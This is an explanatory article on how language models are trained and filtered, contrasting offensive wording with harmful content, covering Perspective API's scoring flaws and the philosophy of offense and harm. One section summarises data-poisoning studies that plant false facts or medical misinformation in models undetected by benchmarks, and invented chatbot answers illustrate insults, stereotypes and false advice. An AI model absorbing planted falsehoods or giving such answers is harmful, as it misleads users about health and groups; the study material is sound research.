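# Surface toxicity and harmful knowledge in language model outputs

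## Language models and the filters applied to their outputs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, following statistical patterns in a very large body of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model's output can be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or otherwise offensive in its wording. It can also convey harmful knowledge, which is anything the model has absorbed and can state, true or false, that is likely to do harm when people believe it or act on it. A chatbot can present a prejudice, a medical error or a dangerous procedure in polite language, and a filter built to catch insults may miss all three.

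### How a model learns to write

The software first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, give the example of "This is preposterous!", which might become six tokens: this, is, prepo, ster, ous and the exclamation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It may always take the most probable token, or it may draw at random from the likelier ones, which is why the same question can bring different answers. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

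P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to raise the probability of the token that comes next at each position. These adjustments don't depend on whether the text is true or polite, so sentences that people often write become probable, including those that contain slurs.

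Few developers publish the text they train their models on. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture of about 5.9 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from web pages in the Common Crawl archive and 13.6% from academic documents. Most of the rest was computer code and mathematics. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04%.

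The team began with 252.6 billion web documents and cut them to 9.7 billion. A blocklist of web addresses removed spam and adult sites. Other rules dropped pages that were too short, too long, repetitive, full of symbols or not in English. The team then removed duplicates and scored each remaining page for quality, using collections of explanations and chatbot conversations as examples of good text. These steps sort pages by source, subject or form. None checks a page's claims against a reference work, so a fluent page of bad medical advice could pass them all. Some developers go further. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), data curation can also help remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

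Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, these are demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training shifts the language model toward answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. The method depends on which faults people notice when comparing answers, and rudeness is easier to notice than a wrong dosage, which takes expertise to spot.

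### Claims as well as style

Fine-tuning changes a model's manner a great deal, but researchers disagree about how much it changes the underlying knowledge. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which formats to use. Critics point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with extensive fine-tuning, which would be odd if the ability were already complete after pretraining.

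Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the dispute measurable by defining a task's complexity, at a given level of performance, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. They then asked how short the program could be if it had access to a model's weights. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, and for some of them a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Before post-training, models could reach the same level, but typically with programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training shortened these by several orders of magnitude, which suggests that it makes an existing ability much easier to reach. However, the tasks test skills, so they provide little direct evidence about whether a model keeps a particular false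 or dangerous claim.

An experiment on Meta's Llama 2 models separates manner from ability more sharply. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) retrained only the base model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, to imitate the chat version. In the smaller of two models, this reduced the toxicity measure from 0.77 to zero and a measure of unsafe answers from 0.66 to zero, matching the chat version on both. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, well short of the chat version's 23.0%. The models are old and small, but the smaller one stopped giving toxic and unsafe answers, by these measures, without any change to the layers that hold most of what it had learned.

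The clearest evidence that models learn claims as well as a way of talking comes from experiments that deliberately plant a claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) generated 40,000 documents consistent with a single false fact, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on the result. They then tested whether the error turned up in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. For most of the 24 planted facts it often did, and the models tended to maintain the false version through several rounds of argument. Blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, took hold less firmly. Ordinary errors on the web are rarely repeated so often within so small a training set.

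In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced just 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training collection with medical misinformation. Models trained on this data were more likely to repeat medical errors. A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports a 4.8% rise in harmful completions. Yet the corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so those tests did not detect the problem.

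### Scores, thresholds and misses

A chatbot consists of a language model and the software that developers build around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs as one component developers can add. Such a filter often relies on a classifier, a second program that takes in a text and returns a score. Toxicity scores like those from Google's Perspective API run from 0 to 1 and estimate how likely readers are to find the text toxic. The operator chooses a threshold, such as 0.7, and the system blocks or flags any text that scores at or above it.

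Google provides adjustable safety filters to developers who build on its Gemini models. Google's *Safety settings* describes a threshold for each category of harm. One setting for hate speech, for example, blocks anything with a low or higher probability of being hate speech. The four adjustable categories in Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* are harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content; misinformation is not included. Developers cannot switch off the separate protections against severe harms, such as dangerous weapons.

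To find out how well a classifier works, its makers need texts that people have already sorted. Suppose they have 1,000 chatbot answers, 50 of them harmful and 950 acceptable, and the classifier gives these results:

| | Harmful answers | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 30 (true positives) | 19 (false positives) |
| Classifier passes | 20 (false negatives, or misses) | 931 (true negatives) |

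Recall is the share of harmful answers that the classifier catches, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The miss rate is the share it passes as acceptable, here 20 out of 50, or 40%. The two always add up to 100%. A false positive is an acceptable answer that the classifier flags, and there are 19 of these, or 2% of the acceptable answers. In a real case, Alber and colleagues also built a screen that checks medical outputs against a database of known biomedical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, for a miss rate of 8.1%.

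Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when harmful texts are rare. The classifier in the table labels 961 of 1,000 answers correctly but misses two of every five harmful answers. Google's machine learning course gives an extreme example in which only 1% of items belong to the class of interest. A classifier that never flags anything would then be useless, even though it would be 99% accurate.

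An operator can reduce the miss rate by lowering the threshold, but this also produces more false positives. It only helps if harmful texts tend to score higher than acceptable ones. If a harmful answer and a harmless one get the same low score, no threshold will separate them, and a stricter setting blocks more of both. The miss rate also depends on what the people who sorted the texts counted as harmful. A classifier might miss 5% of insults but nearly all false medical claims, and someone who sees only the figure for insults will overestimate how well it works.

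### Four answers, one of them rude

Four invented chatbot answers make the problem concrete.

The insult is a reply to a user who wants comments on a job application. It calls the user an idiot who deserves to stay unemployed.

The polite stereotype is a response to a question about what a niece who likes science might study. It warmly recommends nursing over engineering on the grounds that women are naturally suited to caring work.

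The false health claim, made in a sympathetic reply to someone with a cold, is that a course of antibiotics will clear it up within days. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics do not work on viruses.

The hazardous instructions respond to a request for help making something that could seriously injure many people. They are patient in tone, well organized, and accurate enough to use.

Only the insult contains offensive wording, so a check for offensive words would miss the false health claim, the hazardous instructions, and the polite stereotype. A fact-checker would stop the false health claim but pass the hazardous instructions, which do harm because they are correct. The polite stereotype is hard to fact-check because it is phrased as friendly advice, with a sweeping generalization given as the reason.

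### "Knowledge toxicity"

*Challenges and Contributing Factors in the Utilization of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "knowledge toxicity" for the wider problem of models giving out "harmful, misleading, biased, or false information" when they answer questions or generate text. Its examples are stereotyped answers about race, gender or religion, and health answers that are inaccurate or scientifically disproven. The review attributes the problem to biased or mistaken training data and the models' lack of moral judgment.

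The label is useful because it isn't limited to tone, but it groups bias, falsehood and harm under one word, although an answer can have any one of these without the others. The definition cites a 2017 paper by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan. Judging by its title, the paper is about human-like biases in language corpora, which are only part of what the definition covers. The label also uses "knowledge" loosely, as does the term "harmful knowledge". In ordinary English nobody can know something false, but here the word includes mistaken beliefs as well as true ones and means roughly whatever the model has absorbed.

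The review's own demonstration is weak. Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT and ERNIE, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, for their opinion of "Japanese". Both replied with disclaimers about being only an AI. Chen and colleagues infer that obvious knowledge toxicity must have appeared during training and that developers later added the disclaimers to detoxify the models. They may be right, but a cautious developer could have trained the models to give the same disclaimers without seeing a toxic answer first.

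Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024) keep the categories apart in *Large Language Model Safety*. They define toxicity as language that is harmful in tone or intent "regardless of its factual correctness", so an accurate answer in aggressive wording still counts. They treat social bias, misinformation and help with weapons under separate headings. In their scheme, the insult, the polite stereotype, the false health claim and the hazardous instructions could each fall into a different category. "Knowledge toxicity" clearly covers both the stereotype and the health claim, but it covers the instructions only because its definition includes the word "harmful".

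The difference matters when choosing a fix. Chen and colleagues recommend unbiased training data, regular ethical review and a way for users to report errors. Unbiased data might well remove the claim about antibiotics, and perhaps the advice to the niece, but it would not remove the hazardous instructions, because the pages they came from contained no mistakes.

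## Toxicity as offensive wording, and how it is scored

Perspective API is a free web service that estimates how offensive readers will find a short text. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built it to help websites manage their comment sections, and researchers later made it the standard way to measure toxicity in language models. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably make someone leave the discussion.

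The definition combines a judgment about how a comment is expressed with a prediction about how people will respond. It does not depend on whether the comment is true or whether acting on it causes harm. Polite advice to take antibiotics for a cold is therefore not toxic in this sense, although the word "unreasonable" in the definition makes this slightly debatable.

### From comment sections to language models

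*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the part about leaving a discussion to the project's origins in a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in the world of video games. The staff concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations. They also cited a survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed. Human moderators could not read every comment, so Jigsaw set out to automate part of the work with help from Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, which shared 16 million comments that its moderators had already reviewed.

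Some websites use the score to warn commenters before they post a rude message, and others use it to sort the queue so that moderators see the highest-scoring comments first. A site can also publish low-scoring comments without human review, which means relying much more on the classifier.

Language model researchers also turned to Perspective because they had far more text than people could label by hand. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used it in *RealToxicityPrompts* to measure toxicity in model outputs and in at least 80 gigabytes of web text. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training text in 29. Another 50 used it to measure online discussion, 83 tested it against other classifiers or benchmarks, and 18 were critiques.

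### From a comment to a score

For an early version of the classifier, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Jigsaw later added comments from news sites and in other languages, and by 2022 the training data contained 38 million records.

People then rate the comments. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes the task that Jigsaw and Google gave their raters, who choose between "very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" and "not toxic". The raters also answer separate questions about whether the comment contains an insult, a threat, profanity or an attack on someone's identity, but none about whether it is accurate.

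People's ratings of comments become labels for training models. Jigsaw's public Civil Comments collection, distributed through the machine learning library TensorFlow, contains comments from about 50 English-language news sites. Between 3 and 10 people rated most of the comments, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. If 7 out of 10 people call a comment toxic, a model trained on the data might predict a 70% chance that a reader will find it toxic.

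An average of this kind can hide disagreement between groups of readers. Goyal and colleagues gave the same 25,500 comments to African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group who were neither. The average rating from each of the first two groups differed from the control group's by at least one point on about 12% of comments, and was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Of the disputed comments, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those on which the groups agreed. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

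Training then adjusts a neural network until its outputs come close to the labels. Perspective's documentation, which a user quotes in a GitHub discussion, calls the resulting score a probability.

Hartmann and colleagues criticize several of these steps. They argue that the published definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure, but the annotation scheme let raters mark a comment toxic for either alone. A model trained on such labels measures something broader than its definition. The evidence is mixed, because the rating-task wording that Goyal and colleagues reproduce includes both requirements. The looser reading has spread, though. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, describes toxic text as "rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make people want to leave a conversation."

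It matters which half the raters applied, because rude comments don't always drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, and research showing that toxic conversations on Twitter tended to attract more replies.

Another fault is that Perspective scores each text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before, so a friendly joke between teammates gets the same score as the same words from a stranger. Hartmann and colleagues add that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. A long chatbot answer could therefore turn abusive in its third paragraph without affecting the score.

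### Does 0.7 mean 70%?

Researchers disagree about whether a Perspective score is a true probability. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) state in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that Perspective's scores are calibrated, and that a text with a score of 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one with 0.5 but not necessarily ruder. Gehman and colleagues also treat the score as a probability, because Jigsaw adjusted it by isotonic regression, which rescales raw scores to fit the frequencies in a labeled sample while keeping their order.

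Hartmann and colleagues call the same scores uncalibrated. They cite Jigsaw's documentation, according to which the sample behind the adjustment was half toxic and half non-toxic. Real collections of text rarely look like that, and the difference is easy to work out. Suppose the scores are exactly right on the balanced sample. In a collection where a share π of the texts is toxic, and where the texts are otherwise similar, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a text with score s is toxic:

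P(toxic | s) = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

In the Wikipedia test set that Dixon and colleagues used, raters labeled 9.6% of comments as toxic. At that rate, a comment with a score of 0.7 has only about a 20% chance of being labeled toxic, and one with a score of 0.9 has about a 49% chance.

The two positions are therefore less opposed than they look, because the scores could be well calibrated on Jigsaw's sample and still greatly overstate the chance of toxicity in ordinary text. The overstatement does not affect rankings, since the formula leaves the order of texts unchanged, but it matters when researchers count every text above 0.5 as toxic. Perspective was also trained on forum comments, and Welbl and colleagues themselves warn that scoring language model outputs is outside its intended use. For these outputs, it is safer to follow Hartmann and colleagues and not read a score as a percentage.

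### The worst of 25 continuations

Gehman and colleagues used these scores to build RealToxicityPrompts, a test made from 100,000 sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are rare online, so the team took 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. The model being tested continues each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores every continuation.

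Two figures summarize the results. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5. If there are N prompts, and Mᵢ is the highest score among the 25 continuations of prompt i, then:

Expected maximum toxicity = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_N) / N

Probability of toxicity = (number of prompts with Mᵢ > 0.5) / N

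In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 after toxic prompts and 0.52 after non-toxic ones. The probability of at least one toxic output in 25 attempts was 0.87 after toxic prompts and 0.50 after non-toxic ones. A 2.7% chance of toxicity in each attempt would be enough to produce the 0.50 figure, if the chance were the same for every prompt and every attempt, so the figure doesn't mean that half of GPT-3's answers to non-toxic prompts were offensive. The worst case still matters because a product with many users will produce rare outputs every day. *GLaM* describes even 1 toxic suggestion in 100 as likely to be very problematic for applications.

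Welbl and colleagues found that a 20-token continuation can be too short to judge for toxicity. Cutting the text off at a fixed length can also split a harmless word and leave a rude fragment, which may trigger the classifier.

Both metrics depend only on the highest score for each prompt, so a polite stereotype can leave them unchanged. In an invented test with two prompts, one begins "My niece loves science, so I told her", and its highest-scoring continuation gets 0.34. The other is about an angry crowd at a football match, and its highest score is 0.71. The expected maximum toxicity is (0.34 + 0.71) / 2 = 0.525, and the probability of toxicity is 1/2 = 0.5.

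Suppose we replace one of the milder continuations about the niece with the polite stereotype that recommends nursing, and Perspective scores the stereotype at 0.12. We then keep replacing continuations in the same way.

| Stereotypes among the niece's 25 continuations | Highest score for the niece prompt | Expected maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
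| 1 | 0.34 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 0.34 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.415 | 0.5 |

Neither metric changes until the stereotype has replaced every other continuation, and then the model is scored as less toxic than before. This result depends on the stereotype's low toxicity score in the example, but Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses hate speech that readers can recognize only from background knowledge. Welbl and colleagues state that toxicity covers only one kind of harm and that they do not address stereotypes.

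### The same texts, scored again

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, with good reason, since new slurs and code words keep appearing. But users could not stay with an older version, and Jigsaw said it could not announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective in February 2023. The original scores dated from before September 2020.

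When the same text was rescored, the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, according to the paper, although its counts of 21,744 before and 11,676 after give a fall of 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, while 232 went the other way. Of the 25,000 complete sentences originally in the top quarter of the toxicity scale, 5,228 remained there.

Anyone comparing a new model's score with an old published one was therefore likely to see progress that hadn't happened. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs behind HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models. The share of outputs counted as toxic changed for 13 of the models, and one from OpenAI rose from 35th place to 23rd. For one detoxification method, published only a few months earlier, expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% on identical outputs.

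Rescoring only the outputs creates another error. Many researchers kept the 2020 labels for the prompts, so their "toxic" group included thousands of prompts that the newer version scored as harmless. Models gave milder continuations to these prompts, so the models looked less toxic than they would have if the same version had scored both prompts and outputs. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their outputs with the date of scoring, and to rescore old outputs before any comparison.

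### Harmless texts with high scores

Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues traced the problem to the training comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and the model had learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had checked its raters' labels beforehand and the model had done well on test data, but users still found the error.

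As a remedy, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used such terms harmlessly. They then tested the model on made-up sentences, half of them toxic, that named many groups. The chance that a toxic sentence would score higher than a harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%, with almost no loss on ordinary comments. The improvement was small, and related errors kept appearing in later versions.

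Dialect is one source of scoring errors. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which Perspective was more likely to give high scores to comments in African American English than to other comments. In another study they cite, harmless tweets by drag queens were more likely to score as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves in a friendly way, are part of the problem. *Redefining Toxicity* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) gives the example of a supportive phrase in African American English, roughly equivalent to "That's my man!", which contains such a slur and which a classifier might well label as hateful.

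The errors also vary by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10 while its English equivalent scored 0.97, and a study in which German texts scored as more toxic than comparable ones in other languages. Jigsaw did not document who its raters were, so outsiders can't establish the cause of these differences.

False positives do more damage when developers use the scores to filter training text. The filter removes a disproportionate amount of harmless writing by and about the groups concerned, so the model learns less about how they speak. If the developers then evaluate the model with the same classifier, they will not detect this loss, because the model no longer produces the harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags as toxic.

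### Closure and replacements

Perspective API closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another service. After that date, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs or check a published figure, so Hartmann and colleagues have released an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive can serve as a fixed point of comparison but can't score new text.

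No single successor has taken over. Hartmann and colleagues assess several candidates:

- Detoxify is an open classifier that anyone can download and keep. It learned from data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers 7 languages, against Perspective's 18, and its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent.
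- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories. The company can change the model behind it, which would bring back the problem of scores that shift without notice.
- Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that label text according to a written policy. The user supplies the definition of harm, so two teams with different policies may get results that they can't compare.

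Some websites are turning to general-purpose language models instead. Users of the forum software Discourse have discussed doing so because its Perspective plugin will soon stop working. For research, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with a fixed version and calibrated scores.

### The case for a narrow measure

Despite these faults, a score for offensive wording is useful. Perspective is free and returns a score in about a tenth of a second, so a researcher can score millions of outputs, more than any team of people could read. It also spares people from reading some of the highly toxic material, which can cause lasting psychological harm.

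The scores also agree fairly well with human judgment. Gehman and colleagues rated 100 web documents themselves and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them. On 100 texts by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they agreed on 80%, and the correlation between their ratings and the scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The drop fits the warning that the classifier was not trained on model outputs, but a correlation of 0.65 is still substantial.

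Welbl and colleagues made a larger comparison as part of an experiment on detoxification. They prepared 300 texts for each version of the model, and at least three people rated each text. Versions with higher average Perspective scores generally got higher average toxicity ratings from people. The raters often disagreed about individual texts, with an agreement of 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. When readers differ this much, no classifier can match all of them, and averages over many texts are more trustworthy than any single score.

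Results are much worse when researchers use the score to measure something else. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress that compared Perspective with human judgments of political incivility. At the best possible threshold, Perspective reached an F1 of 0.33. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged texts that deserved the flag, and a perfect classifier gets 1. Incivility is much closer to rudeness than a false medical claim or a set of dangerous instructions is.

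## The difference between offending and harming

Long before toxicity classifiers existed, philosophers of law distinguished offense from harm to work out what a government may punish. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use its power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others", a view known as the harm principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* explains that, under this principle, the state may stop a man from beating or robbing someone else but not from smashing his own belongings, even to spare a neighbor the distaste of knowing about it.

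Mill gave no general definition of harm. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, in a four-volume work published between 1984 and 1990, defined it as a setback to someone's interests that results from "wrongful acts or omissions by others". A player who loses a professional tennis match may suffer badly, and so may a shopkeeper who goes out of business because a rival sells something better, but neither has been harmed in Feinberg's sense because nobody has wronged them.

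Offense is a kind of experience. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) quotes Feinberg's division of unhappy but not necessarily harmful experiences into "those that hurt and those that offend". The offended states include disgust, shock, shame and embarrassment, and have little in common except that they don't hurt and everyone dislikes them. A person may feel revolted for an hour and suffer no other loss. People can also be harmed without feeling anything. A thief who empties a savings account has harmed the owner before she notices.

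Mill's principle rules out punishing people merely for causing offense. Feinberg thought the law could sometimes do so, under strict conditions. According to Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense*, the offense must be serious and must violate someone's rights, and the penalty should be about as light as a parking ticket. How easily people can avoid the offense also matters. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, Feinberg would never ban a book for being offensive, since a reader who dislikes it can close it.

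Feinberg defines harm in terms of interests, but philosophers disagree about whether a person's interests consist of pleasure, satisfied desires or certain things that are good for people whatever they want. Joseph Raz, another defender of the harm principle, defined harm as a reduction in someone's prospects, which makes it hard to explain why a brief pain is harmful. Feinberg's condition that harm be wrongful is hard to apply to chatbots. If a program can't do wrong in the way a person can, the wrong must lie with the developer, the operator or the user, and it is often unclear which. The setback to interests is the useful part of the definition for sorting outputs, because bad advice about antibiotics can damage a user's health whether or not anyone deserves blame for it.

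Neither principle settles what a chatbot should say. Mill and Feinberg wanted to limit coercion by the state, and a company that declines to answer a question isn't using that kind of coercion.

### Words, acts and effects

Offense in Feinberg's sense does not always coincide with toxicity, because offense is something a reader feels and toxicity is a feature of wording. Polite wording can also offend. Howard's *Freedom of Speech*, the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, mentions racists who take offense at defenses of racial equality.

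Speech act theory offers a way to separate wording, content and reactions. It grew out of lectures by the British philosopher J. L. Austin, published in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, the theory starts from the idea that people in conversation attend less to sentences than to what speakers do with them, such as requesting, warning, promising and apologizing.

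Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, apply the theory to language models. They distinguish three levels, using the stock example of someone who wants the salt at dinner. The false health claim about antibiotics has the same three levels:

| Level | "Can you pass the salt?" | The answer about antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Locution: the words and their order | Five words in the form of a question | A few sympathetic sentences about having a cold |
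| Illocution: the act | A request | An assertion that antibiotics will cure the cold, which also works as advice |
| Perlocution: the effects | Someone passes the salt | The user takes a drug that can't help |

People can perform the same act with very different words. "May I have the salt, please?" and "Salt! Immediately!" are both requests for salt, but only the first is polite. The effects are harder to predict, because the other diner might pass the pepper instead.

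Many versions of the theory explain the act by what the speaker intends. Corvi and colleagues reject this approach for language models because they don't think the models have intentions. They look instead at how a human reader interprets the output through the conventions people use to understand one another.

Their central claim is that every harm a language model causes is an effect, and so belongs to the third level. They study representational harm, which includes the harm done by stereotyping or demeaning a group, or by denying that it exists. On their account, stereotyping is the act, and the harm is that it helps entrench a social hierarchy, which gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. Some effects occur as the system produces the output, and others come later, such as a change in what a reader believes.

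Separating outputs from their consequences matters for measurement, because researchers who write about AI often use "harm" for both. Corvi and colleagues cite as an example an earlier taxonomy by the researcher Su Lin Blodgett that lists stereotyping alongside a reduced ability to take part in public discussion. Researchers can look for stereotyping in a model's text, but they can't measure reduced participation from outputs alone because it happens to people. To measure it, Corvi and colleagues suggest studying how people behave over time.

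### What a toxicity score picks up

A toxicity score depends mainly on the words. Perspective scores a text without its context, so it has to estimate from the wording what the writer is doing and what effects the text will have. This is how a plain statement such as "I am a gay man" could score as toxic.

Perspective's toxicity score partly reflects what a text does and how it affects readers, as well as how it is worded. Wording is good evidence of some acts, since most threats are worded in recognizable ways, and a neural network responds to combinations of words as well as to single ones. Perspective's definition of toxicity also includes one effect, that a reader may leave the discussion, but this is an immediate reaction. A person with a cold who is kindly advised to take antibiotics has no reason to leave, and the harm comes later, when they take the drug.

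Rewording false advice can make it more offensive without making it more harmful. "Take antibiotics, you idiot, and you'll be fine by Friday" gives the same false advice as the sympathetic version. A classifier trained to detect insults should score it much higher, but the danger to the user's health is no greater and may well be smaller, because people are less inclined to take advice from someone who insults them.

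### Wording against content

Offensive wording and harmful content can occur together or separately, which gives four combinations:

| | Harmful content | Harmless content |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive wording** | A reply that swears at a man with chest pain for making a fuss and tells him to go back to bed | A foul-mouthed but accurate recipe for tomato soup |
| **Polite wording** | Sympathetic advice to take antibiotics for a cold | A courteous and accurate explanation of how to repot a fern |

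A toxicity score can show which outputs in this table are offensive, but not which are harmful. A filter based on it would block the soup recipe and pass the advice about antibiotics. It would also block the reply to the man with chest pain, but only because of the swearing. If the chatbot had kindly told him to go back to bed, the filter would probably have passed the reply, and he would have been more likely to follow it.

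The insult to the job applicant is harder to classify. A single remark from a machine may be merely offensive, but if it persuades the user to stop applying for jobs, it has set back a very important interest.

### Four hard cases

Reclaimed slurs are not always easy to classify as offensive or inoffensive. When a speaker uses one to support a friend, as in the example from Berezin and colleagues, the speaker is praising the friend and probably comes across as warm, so the content is harmless. Whether the wording is offensive depends on who hears it, because the same phrase may please the friend and shock an outsider. Classifying the act instead of the words is also difficult. The taxonomy by Corvi and colleagues includes using a slur to stigmatize someone, and anyone applying that category must first work out whether the speaker is stigmatizing or being friendly. If a chatbot repeats the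 phrase, readers may not take it as the same act, because the chatbot belongs to no community that could reclaim the word.

A history lesson may need to quote vile language from Nazi propaganda to explain how the propaganda worked. Corvi and colleagues distinguish merely mentioning a social hierarchy from entrenching it. For example, the statement that gay people may experience discrimination in their professional lives only mentions a hierarchy. To entrench it, a text must also present the hierarchy as right, give reasons for it, encourage people to act on it, or try to redraw it, for instance by denying that a group exists. They don't discuss quotation, but by the same reasoning the lesson contains offensive wording and its content is harmless. The same quoted words may become harmful again if someone posts them without the lesson.

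Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "Your liver is failing, and if you keep drinking you'll be dead in a year." The patient may find this brutal, but if it is true, hearing it serves his interests, and the doctor has done nothing wrong by saying it. The content is harmless even if the wording offends. But a patient who walks out in anger may not come back for treatment, and then the bluntness has contributed to harm. Perspective's question about leaving a discussion is relevant to health in this one respect. Gentle wording can also contribute to harm, because the patient may not realize how ill he is.

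A courteous defense of child labor is the hardest case. A user might ask for the best argument for letting ten-year-olds work in factories, and the chatbot might write a calm essay about family incomes. The wording is inoffensive, but many readers would find the position repugnant. Mill wanted people to be free to profess and discuss "any doctrine, however immoral it may be considered". Howard notes that Feinberg exempted expressions of opinion, including moral and political opinion, from his offense principle.

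That does not make the essay harmless. Howard stresses that Mill would permit a good deal of harmful speech, because he thought the benefits of open argument outweighed the harm. In Mill's example, people should be free to call corn dealers starvers of the poor in a newspaper, but the law may punish someone who shouts the same thing to an angry mob outside a dealer's house, where no one has time to reply. The essay on child labor could similarly help a student prepare for a debate or help a factory owner persuade poor parents to send him their children. Its place in the table depends on which use is more likely. Even a developer who considers the essay somewhat harmful might decide, for Mill's reasons, that the chatbot should still write it.

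### Waldron and Langton on speech that harms

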